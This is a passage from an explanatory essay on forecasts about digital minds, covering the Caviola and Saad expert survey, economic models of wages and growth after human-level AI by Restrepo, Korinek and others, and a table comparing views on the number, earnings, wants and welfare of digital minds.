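Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relied more heavily on the economic view in essays on his blog in 2021. He wrote about "digital people", computer simulations much like you or me. They could copy themselves, run fast and do short tasks as temporary copies, so he expected an enormous rise in productivity. He added two points that depend less on economics. Digital people could run experiments on willing copies to learn far more about human nature than social scientists can now. Whoever controlled a virtual world could also program it to prevent certain changes, such as the fall of its leaders.

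If social science advanced quickly, society might change in ways that no present theory covers, as Popper's argument would suggest. But if a ruler froze a society in place, its distant future would be unusually easy to predict, at least for anyone who knew what the ruler wanted.

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Shulman and Bostrom focused more on what digital minds could be like than on what they would do. They listed ways a digital mind might gain more than a human from the same resources. For instance, such a mind might need less to live on, have more experiences per hour, or feel more intense pleasure. On many ethical theories, a mind that benefits so much has a strong claim on resources, which could leave very little for humans.

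In one example, digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. For someone who cares only about total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might do well too, because if digital minds made the economy 10,000 times larger, 0.01 per cent of it would equal the whole of today's output. Analysts can work out what a fair division with such possible minds might look like without forecasting that anyone will build them. They couldn't do so if the minds were completely incomprehensible.

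### What experts expected in 2025

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people for numerical estimates for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad used "digital mind" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

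The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that somebody will eventually create one at 73 per cent. The median estimate for creation was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Respondents thought simulated brains were the kind of computer system most likely to be conscious in principle, at 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine-learning systems. But they gave machine learning a 50 per cent chance of coming first and brain simulations only 15 per cent, so most of them had evidently stopped expecting Hanson's route.

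In their questions about growth, Caviola and Saad asked respondents to estimate how long it would take until all digital minds together had as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. They told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so the answers are conditional forecasts, like Hanson's.

| Equivalent number of humans | Median answer | Mean, leaving out those who answered "never" |
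|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

The means are so much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. Even so, half thought a population of digital minds could matter as much as a billion people within five years.

Some of their reasoning was simple economics of the kind Hanson used. If a digital mind needs 10^15 operations a second, a trillion of them need 10^27. One argument in the responses was that this much computing might be available early, since the computing used to train AI was growing 4.6-fold each year and algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year. Together, that is growth of nearly 14-fold a year, or a millionfold in a little over five years. But the 4.6-fold figure is only for computing used in training, which can grow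 faster than the world's total computing for a while by taking a larger share of it.

One survey respondent also described something like Vinge's horizon, finding it "near impossible to put numbers" on anything after the first five years because the possible paths differed so much. Another source of doubt was that some people found a world after a singularity too hard to reason about and so assumed something closer to business as usual. Most respondents also thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AI could match people at almost all economically valuable work, so their forecasts mainly covered the period that Vinge considered unforecastable.

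These numbers are much better evidence of what a particular community believed than of what will happen. Most respondents had some connection to groups that already take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruists and AI safety researchers. The professional forecasters were more doubtful than the rest. Their median for 2040 was 15 per cent, against about 50 per cent for both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists. There were only seven forecasters, so the difference could be due to chance.

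Caviola and Saad put more weight on respondents' written reasons than on the numbers. They found no suitable rule for deciding where one digital mind ends and another begins, so they let respondents use their own. Respondents disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. They expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within ten years of the first one, and much less for giving them civil rights.

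### Economists after human-level AI

Economists were also modelling how digital minds would affect wages and growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumed that computers can eventually do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separated "bottleneck" work, without which growth would eventually stall, from "supplementary" work, which a growing economy can do without. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while live theatre is probably supplementary.

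Restrepo showed that computers must eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output then becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers earn the value of the computing they save, which is AH in total, so their share of income is H/(Q + H).

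Suppose that replicating one person's work takes 10^16 operations a second, at the low end of the range Restrepo cites for a human brain. For eight billion people, H is 8 × 10^25. If Q reaches 10^28, workers receive about 0.8 per cent of all income, and the owners of the computers receive the rest. If Q then grows a hundredfold, the workers' share falls to about 0.008 per cent, although their pay hasn't changed.

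This is close to Hanson's argument that pay falls to the cost of running a copy, but Restrepo's result is better for humans. He finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AI, since people could always set up a separate zone and work there in the old way. He notes that the proof fails if the zone competes with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land. That exception may matter a great deal, because Hanson's emulations would share the planet with humans. Even if total wages rose, some workers could lose heavily.

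Restrepo expects no explosion in growth unless computing power explodes, even when AI does the science. But he takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Vinge expected superhuman minds to speed it up. Restrepo defines superintelligence as a separate concept but doesn't model it. He also declines to say exactly which work would stay with humans, because that depends partly on what future people will value.

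*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gives three scenarios that extend only to 2030. AI raises American output in 2030 above what it would otherwise have been by 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32 per cent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, output is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent. When the researchers put the median answers of 10,980 American adults into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

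Korinek and colleagues call their scenarios "not predictions" and give no probabilities for them. This closely follows the method Vinge recommended in 2005, which was to consider several futures without committing to any one of them. The horizon is also short, but Korinek and colleagues can explain why. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics, and another economist could extend them by adding robots to the model.

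Other economists have tried to identify what would slow the change down. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks AI can't yet do are weak links. If a project has ten steps that each take a week and AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes a week. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits but bring the dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the main limit on growth will be how much of the machines' work humans can afford to check. This is an economic version of Vinge's mild claim, since progress costs more to verify when people understand it less well.

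In the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and colleagues, AI is a kind of equipment. It does work and earns income for its owners, but it doesn't own anything, want anything or suffer. That may be right for present systems, and it keeps the mathematics simple. Hanson's emulations were both workers and people, so he had to ask what they would produce and whether they would accept their lives. Since then, economists have mostly studied the first question and philosophers the second. An economist who treats AI as equipment will miss a change in demand if AI systems start to spend money for themselves.

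### Five questions compared

The table takes Vinge's claim in its strong form. The column on predictable features gives the view of Bostrom and Nielsen.

| Question about digital minds | The future is unknowable | Some features are predictable | Economics still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many will there be? | No forecast beyond the Singularity | An upper limit, from the energy and matter available | If copying is cheap and legal, roughly as many as can earn their running costs |
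| What will they earn? | No forecast | No figure, but competing minds should respond to prices | Close to the cost of running one more copy |
| What will they want? | Analogies only | Resources and survival in most cases; final goals only if we know who or what shaped them | For emulations, much what the scanned people wanted, until selection and editing change them |
| Will a single agent take control? | No forecast | Separate conditional forecasts for one agent and for many | Probably not, if progress comes in small steps; little to say if one does |
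| Will their lives be good? | No forecast, though our treatment of animals is a warning | Depends on their design and on whether they are conscious | Volunteers would expect their copies' lives to be worth living; no test of whether the copies feel anything |
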